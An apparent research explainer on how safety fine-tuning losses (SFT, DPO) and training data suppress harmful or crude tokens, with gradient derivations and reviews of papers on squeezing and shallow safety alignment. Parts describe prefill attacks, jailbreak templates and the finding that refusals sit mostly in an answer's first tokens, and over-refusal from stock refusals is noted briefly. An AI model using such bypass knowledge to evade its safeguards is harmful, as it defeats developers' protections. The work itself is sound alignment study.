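# Does safety post-training suppress forbidden words through its loss function or through its training data?

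## The question and how suppression is measured

In safety post-training, developers teach a language model that can already predict text to decline harmful requests and to avoid violent, sexual, insulting or dangerous content. Afterwards the model gives such content less probability than before. This training uses a set of examples and a loss function, which is a formula that scores the model's predictions on those examples. Training adjusts the model to lower that score. The fall in probability could come mostly from the loss function or mostly from the examples. The answer has some practical importance because a developer whose model has trouble with plain words in a medical record or a war memoir needs to know which of the two to change.

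### Scores, probabilities and the order of training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit, and a function named the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, and the share held by a token or group of tokens is its probability mass. If training raises only the logit of "I" at the start of an answer, every other token there loses probability even though its own logit hasn't changed. Suppression means a fall in the probability of unwanted tokens relative to an earlier version of the model in the same context, so you can't tell from suppression alone whether training lowered the logits of those tokens or raised the logits of others.

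Training usually starts with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a common sequence after that: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and an automatic checker or a judge model scores them. The stages and their order can vary. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the saved models that developers released after each stage, and for Apertus 1.5, another open model, reinforcement learning comes before DPO. One Olmo 3 line skips SFT.

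An SFT record contains a prompt and one answer for the model to imitate. The prompt might ask how to hide a license plate in order to steal gas, and the answer might be "I must decline this request." *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used similar safety records, built from harmful prompts in two public datasets and eight stock refusals. The SFT loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the supplied answer, so training makes that answer more likely.

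A preference pair holds a prompt and two answers. For the license plate, the chosen answer would again be a refusal, and the rejected answer would explain how to cover the plate. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) takes both from the model itself: it samples three answers to each harmful prompt and forms a pair when the model has produced a refusal of its own accord and also an unsafe completion. DPO then widens the gap between the two answers, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. Writing p for the model in training and r for the reference, the loss, as Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, state it in slightly different notation, is

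loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) ÷ r(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) ÷ r(rejected) ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss penalises drift from the reference.

### Which words count

A transgressive token is a word or word-piece that carries content safety training discourages, such as a slur, an explicit sexual term or a step in a dangerous procedure. Someone has to list these tokens, and lists made for one purpose can be reused for another. The makers of C4, a large web corpus, removed every document that contained any word from a blocklist. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), that list, which includes "sex", was first used to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocompletions. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives sample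 sentences with words that blocklists often contain, such as "violence", "abortion" and "gays", the last in a remark about whether gay people have enough political power.

*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that even a slur may be acceptable in some contexts, and that some listed words have inoffensive uses. A history of lynching or a novel with a convincing villain needs words that a harassing message should not contain.

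Replacing the list with a trained classifier moves the judgement into the classifier, and classifiers can disagree. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), one classifier agreed with another on only 35.8% of the sentences that the other had flagged as harmful. Word lists also fail almost completely on dangerous procedures, which use the same words as any recipe ("heat", "filter", "add slowly"). The preceding text makes "heat" transgressive, so any measurement of suppression has to fix the context as well as the word. It should also include contexts where the word is appropriate, to distinguish a model that has learned when to avoid the word from one that has lost it altogether.

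### Three places where suppression can sit

When a model produces a slur less often after post-training, the change may be in the first words of its answers, which commit it to refusing or complying. It may instead be in the wording of the answers that comply, or in ordinary text that contains no request, such as a half-finished sentence in a news story.

Researchers can study the first words with forced continuation, in which they give the model a fixed text and record its probability for each next token, without sampling. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with the base model Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model generated safe answers to harmful questions, both models processed those answers token by token, and the researchers averaged how much more probability the tuned model gave to each token in the vocabulary. "I" had the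 largest average increase, and the top ten also included "'m", "provide", "can", "cannot" and "assistant". These words are typical of refusals, as expected when the fixed texts are safe answers to harmful questions. The ranking doesn't show which tokens lost probability, and a slur has little probability to lose in the middle of "I'm sorry, but I cannot".

In a second experiment in the same paper, Wang and colleagues added 5 to the logits of the 50 highest-ranked tokens at every step of writing. Attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful answer, dropped from 33.5% to 0.5%. With the same boost to random tokens, it was 35.0%. Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any untouched token by about 148, but the ratio between two untouched tokens, such as a slur and its polite synonym if neither is boosted, doesn't change at that step. So a model can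 become almost perfectly safe on this measure without changing its preference between crude and polite wording.

Wording inside compliant answers is harder to measure, because the model first has to comply. One way around this is to write the beginning of the answer for the model. In the prefill attack that Kumar and colleagues use as a test, the model continues from the first 20 tokens of a known harmful answer. But a judge model (GPT-4o-mini) marks the whole answer as harmful or safe, so a model that breaks off to apologise and a model that carries on in milder words both count as safe.

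For ordinary text, a benchmark hosted on GitHub and last updated in April 2026 measures the "flinch", its term for how much a model lowers the probability of a charged word where that word is the obvious next token in a sentence. The text contains no request to refuse, so this is the most direct measure of suppression in the narrow sense. The size of a flinch does not identify its cause, which may even predate post-training.

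### Splitting the fall in two

For answers to requests, a little arithmetic keeps the opening and the wording apart. Let P(word) be the chance that an answer contains a given transgressive word. Ignoring refusals that repeat the word ("I can't help you build a bomb"),

P(word) = P(comply) × P(word given comply)

Suppose that before post-training the model complies with 90% of some set of requests, and that 20% of its compliant answers contain the word. Then P(word) is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Here are three ways to bring it down to about 0.02:

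| | P(comply) | P(word given comply) | P(word) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Only compliance falls | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 90% |
| Only the wording changes | 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Both fall by a factor of three | 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.02 | 70% |

Counting how often the word appears can't distinguish the last three rows. The number of refusals changes sharply in the second row but not at all in the third. Attack success rate falls between these two measures, since the judge reads the whole answer and may judge a compliant one harmless if its wording has become mild enough. But the judge returns a single verdict, which doesn't separate refusal from mild wording.

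Most safety evaluations report refusals or harmful answers, which are evidence about P(comply). They are evidence about the probability of a particular word only to the extent that the other factor stayed constant, and they usually provide no way to check that it did. The decomposition doesn't apply to ordinary text, because there is no request to comply with.

### The two explanations

The loss explanation attributes suppression mainly to the form of the training signal. Cross-entropy has a term for the supplied answer but none for any particular bad word, so SFT on refusals can lower a slur's probability only by raising the probability of other tokens. A preference loss also has a term for the rejected answer, so it can directly lower the probability of that answer's words, by an amount that depends on the gradients. If this explanation is right, two copies of a model trained on the same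 text with different losses should assign clearly different probabilities to transgressive words, and the difference should be largest for words that occurred in rejected answers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) come close to this view for refusals when they conclude that "training method, not just data, reshapes how refusal is computed internally".

The data explanation is that a model learns to write like its training examples, and that the loss mostly just transmits what they contain. With either loss, training on refusals produces refusals, and training on frank, helpful answers produces frankness. On this view, changing the examples while keeping the loss fixed should raise or lower suppression a lot, while changing the loss and keeping the examples fixed should affect it only a little. The data explanation also predicts that training on refusals should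 lower P(comply) and leave the wording of compliant answers roughly unchanged, while training on polite, compliant answers should suppress forbidden words within those answers and leave P(comply) roughly unchanged.

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says, gives some support to the data explanation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied this behaviour in the DPO stage of Olmo 3. The data for that stage fall into three parts, and the researchers trained on two of them separately, using the DPO loss both times. Pairs in which GPT-4.1 had picked the better answer led to a lower rate of sycophantic agreement than pairs that contrasted a large model's answers with a small model's. This shows that pair data can change behaviour under a fixed preference loss, but agreeing with a user is quite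 different from using a slur, so it doesn't show that the data affect the use of forbidden words.

Both explanations could be partly right. The loss function might determine how strongly words are suppressed, while the training data determines which words are affected. Measuring how much each contributes requires varying one while holding the other fixed, which is difficult.

### Why a change of loss tends to change the data

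Switching from SFT on refusals to DPO changes the training data as well as the loss. The DPO loss can't be computed without a rejected answer, which takes up half of the bracket in the formula above. For a harmful prompt, the natural rejected answer is a harmful one, which often contains the forbidden words. The DPO model therefore sees harmful text, marked as bad, that the SFT model never saw as answers. SFT on refusals uses no rejected answers, and the eight stock refusals in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* have no blank for the topic of the request, so no slur or procedure from a prompt can appear in an answer the model learns to imitate.

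The preference data for NVIDIA's model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) come close to isolating what gets added. Its developers drew the prompts from the same datasets as the safety part of SFT, and for harmful prompts they generated the chosen answers with a similar strategy. The new ingredient was the rejected answers: harmful outputs that they obtained through jailbreak templates (stock wrappers that trick a model into complying) or by asking directly and keeping whatever a safety classifier flagged. (These pairs trained a reward model, a scorer for reinforcement learning, and the released model doesn't rely on DPO. The make-up of the data is the point here.)

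Nguyen and colleagues had the same problem in an experiment meant to hold the training data fixed while comparing SFT with ORPO, a different preference loss. SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so they matched the BeaverTails prompts against the original dataset, which gave a training set of 11,179 prompts. On one set of harmful requests, attack success for Gemma-2-9B was 31.0% after SFT and 0.0% after ORPO. The loss may well explain this large gap, but so may the rejected answers or the different set of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also count a third method, SFT with written-out reasoning before each safety decision, as another training objective, although it differs from plain SFT in its training text.

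Even training on a single shared dataset doesn't settle the question. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) trained a small model, OPT-350M, on HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference pairs from Anthropic. SFT used only the chosen answers, while DPO used both chosen and rejected answers. The DPO model scored 36% on harmlessness, below both the SFT model (48%) and the base model (42%). This is weak evidence, because with 50 test prompts the gap between SFT and DPO is only six answers, and SFT made two passes over the data while DPO made one. The rejected answers in HH-RLHF could plausibly explain why DPO scored lower. When Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check the single-turn part of the dataset, it classified 87.2% of the rejected answers as safe. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a senator's home address and the rejected answer is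 the refusal, so DPO on that pair trains the model to refuse less.

So knowing that a model was trained with DPO doesn't tell us what its training data contained. In PKU-SafeRLHF, another popular dataset, the same judge rated 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two answers and both were often bad. *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses needless refusals of harmless prompts as rejected answers. For its reasoning models, *Olmo 3* takes rejected answers from a much weaker model without filtering them, and only 11,881 of the 200,000 DPO prompts come from safety datasets. This method doesn't guarantee that a rejected answer contains anything transgressive.

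Using the same prompts doesn't fully separate the effect of the loss from that of the training data. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares two losses on the same prompts and attributes the gains to the change of loss. But under one loss the model imitates answers prepared in advance, and under the other it learns from answers it samples during training, so the text differs too.

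## What each loss does to a token's probability

On paper, unlike in most training runs, you can change the loss and hold everything else fixed. You can apply one update from each loss to the same next-token choice and track the probability of every word involved.

### The two gradients

Suppose a model has read a prompt and is about to produce one token. Write z_i for the logit of token i and p_i for its probability. If the training text supplies token t at this place, the cross-entropy loss is

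loss = −log p_t = −z_t + log( sum of exp(z_j) over the whole vocabulary )

To lower the loss, training needs its gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each logit changes. The term −z_t contributes −1 for the supplied token and 0 for all the others. The derivative of the logarithm is exp(z_i) divided by the sum, which is just p_i. Gradient descent then moves every logit a little way against its derivative:

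change in z_i = η × ( y_i − p_i )

Here y_i is 1 for the supplied token and 0 for every other token, and the learning rate η sets the step size.

The supplied token's logit rises by η(1 − p_t), and every other logit falls by η times that token's own probability. When the model already gives the supplied token a probability near 1, the logits barely change. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for refusal training. A word with probability 0.30 also gets a downward push 300 times as strong as a slur with probability 0.001. This ratio is the same whichever other token the training text supplies at that step, because cross-entropy lowers the logit of each unsupplied token in proportion to its current probability.

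For answers one token long, the DPO loss from the previous section is −log σ(βm), with

m = log( p(chosen) ÷ r(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) ÷ r(rejected) )

where r, β and σ mean the same as before. The derivative of −log σ(x) is −(1 − σ(x)), and the reference contributes no derivative of its own because training doesn't change it. Writing a for σ(βm), the step is

change in z_i = η × β(1 − a) × [ (y⁺_i − p_i) − (y⁻_i − p_i) ]

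where y⁺_i is 1 for the chosen token only and y⁻_i is 1 for the rejected token only. The two p_i terms cancel. What remains raises the chosen token's logit by ηβ(1 − a), lowers the rejected token's logit by the same amount and leaves every other logit where it was. The rejected token's current probability has dropped out of the bracket, so at the start of training a slur at 0.001 gets the same downward push as a word at 0.30.

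Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, carry the derivation over to whole answers, where the weight β(1 − a) multiplies the gradient at every token of both. The number a measures how much further the model separates the pair than the reference does. It is one half when training starts, since the model and the reference are then identical, and it approaches 1 as the gap widens, so pairs that the model has already separated count for less and less. With β = 0.1 the weight starts at 0.05. By the time it has dropped to 0.01, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has grown about 3.5 billion times. (That sounds absurd, but over a hundred tokens it comes to about 25% per token.)

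### Four words and one step

A user asks for a single word to describe his brother's driving. The model might open with a refusal ("Sorry"), a mild word ("Careless"), a blunt obscenity or something else. We treat the logits of these four options as free parameters, so a step can move each one without changing anything else in the model. We set η to 1 for cross-entropy and the product ηβ(1 − a) to 1 for the preference loss.

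For SFT on the refusal word, the logits change by +0.9, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1. Multiplying each starting probability by the exponential of its change gives 0.246, 0.303, 0.222 and 0.090. These add up to 0.862, and dividing by that sum gives the second row of the table. The other rows follow in the same way.

| Step | Refusal | Mild | Blunt | Other | Blunt ÷ mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.60 |
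| SFT on the refusal word | 0.285 | 0.352 | 0.258 | 0.105 | 0.73 |
| SFT on the mild word | 0.074 | 0.672 | 0.181 | 0.074 | 0.27 |
| Preference: refusal chosen, blunt rejected | 0.277 | 0.509 | 0.112 | 0.102 | 0.22 |
| Blunt word pushed down alone | 0.093 | 0.690 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.18 |

SFT on the refusal lowers the blunt word's probability even though the blunt word appears in no training example. But the mild word loses more, because SFT pushes each word down in proportion to its probability and the mild word started higher. Among answers that don't refuse, the blunt word's share rises from 33% to 36%. This step therefore makes the model comply less often but makes its compliant answers very slightly cruder. Repeating the step increases both effects. After three steps, the refusal has a probability of 0.68, the mild word 0.14 and the blunt word 0.12, a blunt-to-mild ratio of 0.84.

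Refusal training suppresses rare words even less. If one of the "other" words is a slur with probability 0.001, the first step on the refusal raises the slur's probability by about 16%, because its logit hardly moves while the likelier words lose probability. After three steps, the slur's probability is about 17% below its starting value, and the blunt word's is 60% below. In this simplified setting, refusal training suppresses a rare slur almost entirely by making the refusal more likely, and barely lowers the slur's own logit.

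The preference step raises the refusal to 0.277, nearly the same as SFT did, so counting refusals would barely distinguish the two models. But the blunt word drops to 0.112 while the mild word and the rest rise slightly, and the blunt word's share of the non-refusing answers halves, from 33% to 16%. The loss explanation is most convincing here, because the two steps produce similar amounts of refusal but very different amounts of bluntness.

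But the third row used plain cross-entropy. Its example put a better word where the bad one would have gone, and that alone lowers the ratio of blunt to mild to 0.27. SFT on the refusal, with the same loss, gives 0.73. Switching from that to the preference step lowers the ratio to 0.22, but the preference step also needed extra data, the rejected word. So even in a four-word model, changing the loss doesn't obviously have a bigger effect than changing the text.

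SFT on the mild word also lowers the probabilities of the refusal and the other words, from 0.100 to 0.074, whereas the preference step doesn't change the ratio between the mild word and the "other" words. If the logits can vary independently, it follows from the algebra that a loss with a term for rejected text, unlike cross-entropy on good answers, can single out one word, however unlikely that word already is.

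### The squeezing effect

The table's last row shows a step that pushes the blunt word down without pulling anything up. It is the cross-entropy step with its sign reversed:

change in z_i = η × ( p_i − y⁻_i )

(Unlikelihood training, a related but gentler method, also scales the downward push by roughly the word's current probability when that probability is small.) Every logit except the blunt word's now rises by its token's probability, so the mild word's logit rises by 0.5 and the refusal's by only 0.1. The mild word gains slightly more probability than the blunt word loses, ending at 0.690, while the refusal falls from 0.100 to 0.093 even though its logit went up. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. Probability moves to the token that was already the most likely, and other tokens can lose probability along with the one that training pushed down.

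The step multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of its logit's change, then divides by the average of these factors across all tokens, weighted by their old probabilities. A token's probability therefore rises if its factor is above the average and falls if it is below. The rejected token has the smallest factor, because its logit is the only one that fell, so its probability must fall. Among the rest, the most likely token has the largest factor, so its probability must rise. Whether the other tokens' probabilities rise or fall depends on the average. If one token holds nearly all the probability, the average is very close to that token's factor, and every other token's probability falls.

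For very small steps the condition has a simple form. A token other than the rejected one gains if

p_i > ( sum of all the squared probabilities ) − p(rejected)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06. The refusal's probability, 0.10, is above this threshold, so a tiny step would have raised it slightly. The unit step is large enough to lower it, which agrees with Ren and Sutherland's finding that a larger learning rate amplifies the effect. Many tiny steps would eventually lower it too, because the threshold rises above the refusal's probability as the mild word becomes more likely and the blunt word less likely.

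The same condition explains why squeezing gets worse when the rejected word is unlikely. The last term is the rejected word's own probability, and the smaller it is, the higher the threshold another word must clear to gain probability. An unlikely word also has little probability to lose, so almost all of the top word's gain has to come from the other words. If the blunt word starts at 0.01 instead of 0.30 and the others are scaled up in proportion, the refusal starts at 0.141, the mild word at 0.707 and the rest at 0.141. The same push then raises the mild word to 0.813 and lowers the refusal to 0.092. The blunt word loses 0.008 and the mild word gains 0.106, with more than nine tenths of that gain coming from words that training had no reason to change.

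The effect of squeezing on safety training depends heavily on which word is already most likely. In the example it was the mild one, so squeezing made the model politer. If the word at 0.50 had been an even worse obscenity, the same step would have raised it to 0.69. Ren and Sutherland point out more generally that the most likely tokens needn't form an answer anyone prefers, and that squeezing reinforces whatever the model already favoured. Earlier training data, not the preference loss, determines what that is.

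### Evidence for squeezing

Ren and Sutherland first tried a toy classifier with 50 classes. When every class started with a probability near 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the others. They then started from a distribution with most of its probability on classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the likeliest, mainly raised classes 6, 9 and 10. Pushing down class 42, which began at about 0.00001, sharply raised class 11 and lowered all the rest. The pattern was more obvious with 1,000 classes, and language models have far larger vocabularies.

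For language models, they ran SFT and DPO on 5,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF and, separately, 5,000 from UltraFeedback, using open models of roughly 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. At intervals they recorded the log-probabilities of fixed answers, including the chosen and rejected ones, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and strings of random words. After enough DPO, all of these log-probabilities were falling, including those of the chosen answers, a phenomenon known as likelihood displacement. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers recorded, at every position in each chosen answer, the log-probability of whichever token the model currently ranked first. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answer itself by less, from −130 to −90.

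This fits the theory, but the top-ranked token can change between measurements. The rising total therefore shows that the model's predictions grew more peaked, but not that any particular word gained the probability.

Ren and Sutherland provide better evidence by testing an intervention. If squeezing is worst for unlikely rejected answers, making those answers likelier before DPO should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, then the usual DPO. The probabilities of the other answers they tracked fell more slowly, and the probability of the top-ranked tokens dropped at the start of DPO, as expected if the rejected answers had become the most likely ones. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.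 Both runs used the same DPO loss, settings and pairs, so the earlier SFT data changed how much damage the preference loss did.

The experiment didn't study forbidden words. Kumar and colleagues found that most of the rejected answers in the single-turn part of HH-RLHF are safe, and each measurement is a total over a whole answer. A developer who used the same method on harmful rejected answers would first have to train the model to produce harmful text, then rely on DPO to undo it. The experiment didn't test whether DPO would remove harmful text completely.

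This evidence comes from DPO, although the preference row of the table shows no squeezing. In that row, the chosen and rejected words competed for the same place, so the p_i terms cancelled. Ren (2025) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, that the terms cancel completely only while the two answers share the same preceding text. Suppose the refusal begins "Sorry" and the harmful answer begins "Sure". From the second word on, training raises the probability of words after "Sorry" and lowers the probability of other words after "Sure", so nothing cancels exactly. A forbidden word usually appears well into the rejected answer, so its situation is closer to the table's last row than to the preference row. Pairs that differ in a single word would preserve the cancellation right up to that word, so the effect of the same loss depends partly on how the pairs are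 designed.

Ren also tested the combined effect in a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. He drew both the "good" and the "bad" sequences at random from the same distribution, so the data contained no preference to learn. Training on the good sequences alone made the predictions flatter. Adding the bad ones with a negative sign made the predictions more peaked, so the negative term must have caused the sharpening.

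DPO's own weight offers only partial protection, because it depends on how far the pair has moved from the reference and not on how unlikely the rejected answer was to begin with. An answer that was already nearly impossible under the reference still starts at a = 0.5, with the full push. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), who work on models that describe images, add that the weight fades too slowly when a is between about 0.8 and 0.99. At 0.8 it is still 40% of its starting value. They multiply the rejected answer's term by a second weight, which approaches zero as that answer's average log-probability per token falls below a set floor. On a standard captioning benchmark, their method scored 142.6, against 136.9 for ordinary DPO. Caption scores are only indirect evidence about where probability went, and the method also changed the SFT stage, although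 the researchers credit most of the gain to the new weight.

*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They measured how often at least one of 128 attempts at a problem was correct, which didn't rise steadily with more training. They attribute this to squeezing, which would leave the model with fewer kinds of solution to try. That's a reasonable guess, but a model can lose variety for other reasons, and they didn't track individual token probabilities in that test.

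### When words share parameters

In a real network, the same parameters produce every logit in every context, so an update that changes one token's logit in one context also changes logits for other tokens and in other contexts.

Some of the leak happens within a single position. A language model computes a logit by comparing a vector h, which summarises the text so far, with an output vector w_i for each token: z_i = w_i · h. Suppose a preference step changes only h. The step moves h towards the chosen word's vector and away from the rejected word's, and the change in any token's logit is proportional to

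w_i · ( w(chosen) − w(rejected) )

A word whose vector resembles the rejected word's therefore falls with it, and near-synonyms often have similar vectors. Suppose that in the four-word example every vector has length 1, the mild and blunt words have a similarity of 0.8 (a made-up value), and all other pairs have a similarity of zero. The preference step then gives 0.385 for the refusal, 0.318 for the mild word, 0.156 for the blunt word and 0.141 for the rest. The ratio of blunt to mild falls only to 0.49, compared with 0.22 for free logits, and the mild word loses over a third of its probability. With these similar vectors, the same loss no longer singles out the blunt word very well.

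The rest of the leak runs between contexts. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one small update as a product:

change in log-probabilities at o ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

u is the training text, and o is any other text on which the model might be measured. G(u) is the gradient on the logits, the part that the loss determines. K(o, u), the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a parameter change made for u also moves the logits at o. A(o) accounts for the fact that probabilities must add up to 1. DPO has one product of these three terms for the chosen answer and another, with the opposite sign, for the rejected answer. Treating the logits as free means assuming that K is zero between different contexts, which is not true of any useful language model.

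In Ren and Sutherland's SFT runs, training on chosen answers at first also made the rejected answers to the same questions more likely, although the model never trained on them. Only later did the rejected answers become less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to two effects: learning one answer raises the probability of similar ones, but this weakens over time and crowding-out eventually outweighs it. Random strings of words, which resemble nothing in the training set, became less likely from the start. So SFT on polite answers could temporarily raise the probability of ruder but otherwise similar answers. How long that lasts would depend on how similarly the model treats the two kinds of answer.

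The model became steadily more likely to answer a question with the answer to a different training question. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may cause some hallucinations. In a model trained on a few stock refusals, the same mechanism would make refusals more likely on prompts that don't call for them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the decomposition to this over-refusal, but only to the first token of the answer, where the formula holds without the complications of a long sequence.

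DPO also changes the probability of answers that weren't in the training data. Unseen paraphrases of rejected answers lost probability faster than unseen paraphrases of chosen ones. This suggests that using a preference loss to suppress one blunt phrasing will also suppress its close variants, which is usually what a developer wants. But answers don't need similar meanings to affect each other's probability. Answers written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another whatever their topic, and Ren and Sutherland suspect that shared turns of phrase are responsible. If so, training against rejected answers that all come from one model might make that model's style less likely along with the harmful content.

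How much training on one text changes a token's probability in another is an empirical question. The product formula describes one small step, and adding up thousands of steps requires the relative sizes of K to stay fairly stable, which Ren and Sutherland assume and check on small models. K can't be determined from the loss alone, because it depends on the network and on the two texts being compared. Suppose a developer rejects a slur in a harassing message and wants to know whether the word will also become less likely in a history of lynching. The calculation needs both texts, and in practice the quickest way to find out is to train the model and measure the word's probability in each.

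## Why the first words of an answer change most

Researchers who compare a base model with its safety-trained version find most of the difference in the first few words of the answer. The SFT and DPO losses both add up one term per token, and neither explicitly gives early tokens more weight than later ones. So the larger change in early tokens must come either indirectly from how the losses are calculated or from the training examples.

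### The measurement

The finding goes back to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, who named it shallow safety alignment. They took the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo answer them. They then used forced continuation on these harmful answers with two pairs of models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and the aligned version of each. At every position they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the aligned and the base model:

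KL = sum of a_i × log( a_i ÷ b_i ) over the whole vocabulary

a_i and b_i are the probabilities that the aligned and the base model give token i after the same prompt and the same beginning of the answer. The sum is zero when both models give every token the same probability. For both pairs of models, the sum was much higher over the first few tokens of the answer than later.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) had already reported a similar pattern for post-training in general. The base and aligned models ranked the same token first at most positions, and the exceptions were mainly stylistic words and safety disclaimers. Qi and colleagues tied the pattern to safety and measured it on harmful text. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later found the same decline in Llama 3.1 8B, where the KL divergence fell from about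 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 further on.

Training can make a rare word much less likely at a position where the KL is low. Suppose the base model gives a slur a probability of 1% at some late position, and training makes it 100 times less likely, sharing the freed probability among the other words in proportion. The KL at that position is then only 0.0095. Even removing words that together held 39% of the probability, and sharing it in the same way, would give a KL of only 0.5. So the KL shows where most of the change happens, and that change is mostly about refusing or complying. A forbidden word could become much less likely in the middle of an answer without noticeably raising the KL there.

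### A refusal that finishes itself

Aligned models use very few openings for their refusals. On HEx-PHI, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the aligned version of Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues gave the base models openings like these, let them write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge the results.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
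|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making a refusal likely in the opening words and leaving the rest of the answer to the base model.

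Lyu and colleagues try to prove that gradient descent takes this shortcut. They call the tendency of a model to carry on in the direction an answer has already taken autoregressive consistency, and they assume a strong form of it. For any small number ε, there is a position t_c in the answer after which

p_base( next token of the answer ) > 1 − ε

The assumption covers refusals and harmful answers alike. Once either kind is under way, the base model is nearly certain of each following token.

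The next step concerns the softmax. If p_i is the probability of token i, a small rise in its own logit raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i), and a small rise in another token's logit lowers it at the rate p_i p_j. When one token holds nearly all the probability, all of these rates are close to zero. Lyu and colleagues collect them in a matrix A and show that

sum of the squared entries of A ≤ 1 − sum of p_i² ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)² < 2ε

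If the logits change at a rate of at most C as the parameters change, the gradient of a late token's log-probability has a length below C√(2ε) ÷ (1 − ε). In SFT, the late tokens together contribute at most this bound times the number of late tokens. DPO sums such terms over both the chosen and the rejected answer, so its limit is 2β times as large if the answers are equally long. Both limits approach zero as ε does.

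The theorem extends this from one update to many. Each update makes the model a little less certain at late positions, which loosens the limit on the next update, and the proof accounts for how fast this happens. If the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps, the next-token probabilities at late positions end up within a chosen distance of the base model's under either loss. On this account, the shallowness comes from what the base model could already do, not from anything peculiar to SFT or DPO.

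### How much of the theorem survives measurement

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then settled around 0.5. They say this supports a soft version of the assumption, and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where there are many ways to say the same thing.

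The proof needs a small ε. With ε = 0.01, the limit on each late token's gradient is about 0.14C. With ε = 0.5, the limit is 2C, which rules nothing out because no token's gradient can exceed about 1.41C anyway. By the cross-entropy step in the previous section, a supplied token with probability 0.5 still gets half the largest possible upward push. That push is smaller, but it applies to many late tokens. One refusal that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama-2-7B-Chat ran to 325 tokens.

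The average may hide a sharper pattern. If half the tokens in a refusal were nearly certain and the other half nearly impossible to guess, the average would also be 0.5, but the gradient would come almost entirely from the hard-to-guess tokens. *Nudging* (2024) offers some evidence for this. It compared base and aligned predictions at each token of answers written by aligned versions of Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B. The less certain the base model was, the more often the two models disagreed about the most likely token. So uncertainty may matter more than position, and the start of an answer may simply be where the base model is most uncertain.

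For SFT on refusals, the measured pattern also has a simpler explanation. Qi and colleagues measured positions inside harmful answers, and a refusal dataset has no examples of what to write in the middle of one, so SFT doesn't train those positions directly, however confident the base model is. DPO does, because its rejected answers include those positions, which makes it the more interesting test of the theorem. But all the training runs that Lyu and colleagues report use SFT, so only the proof supports the DPO half.

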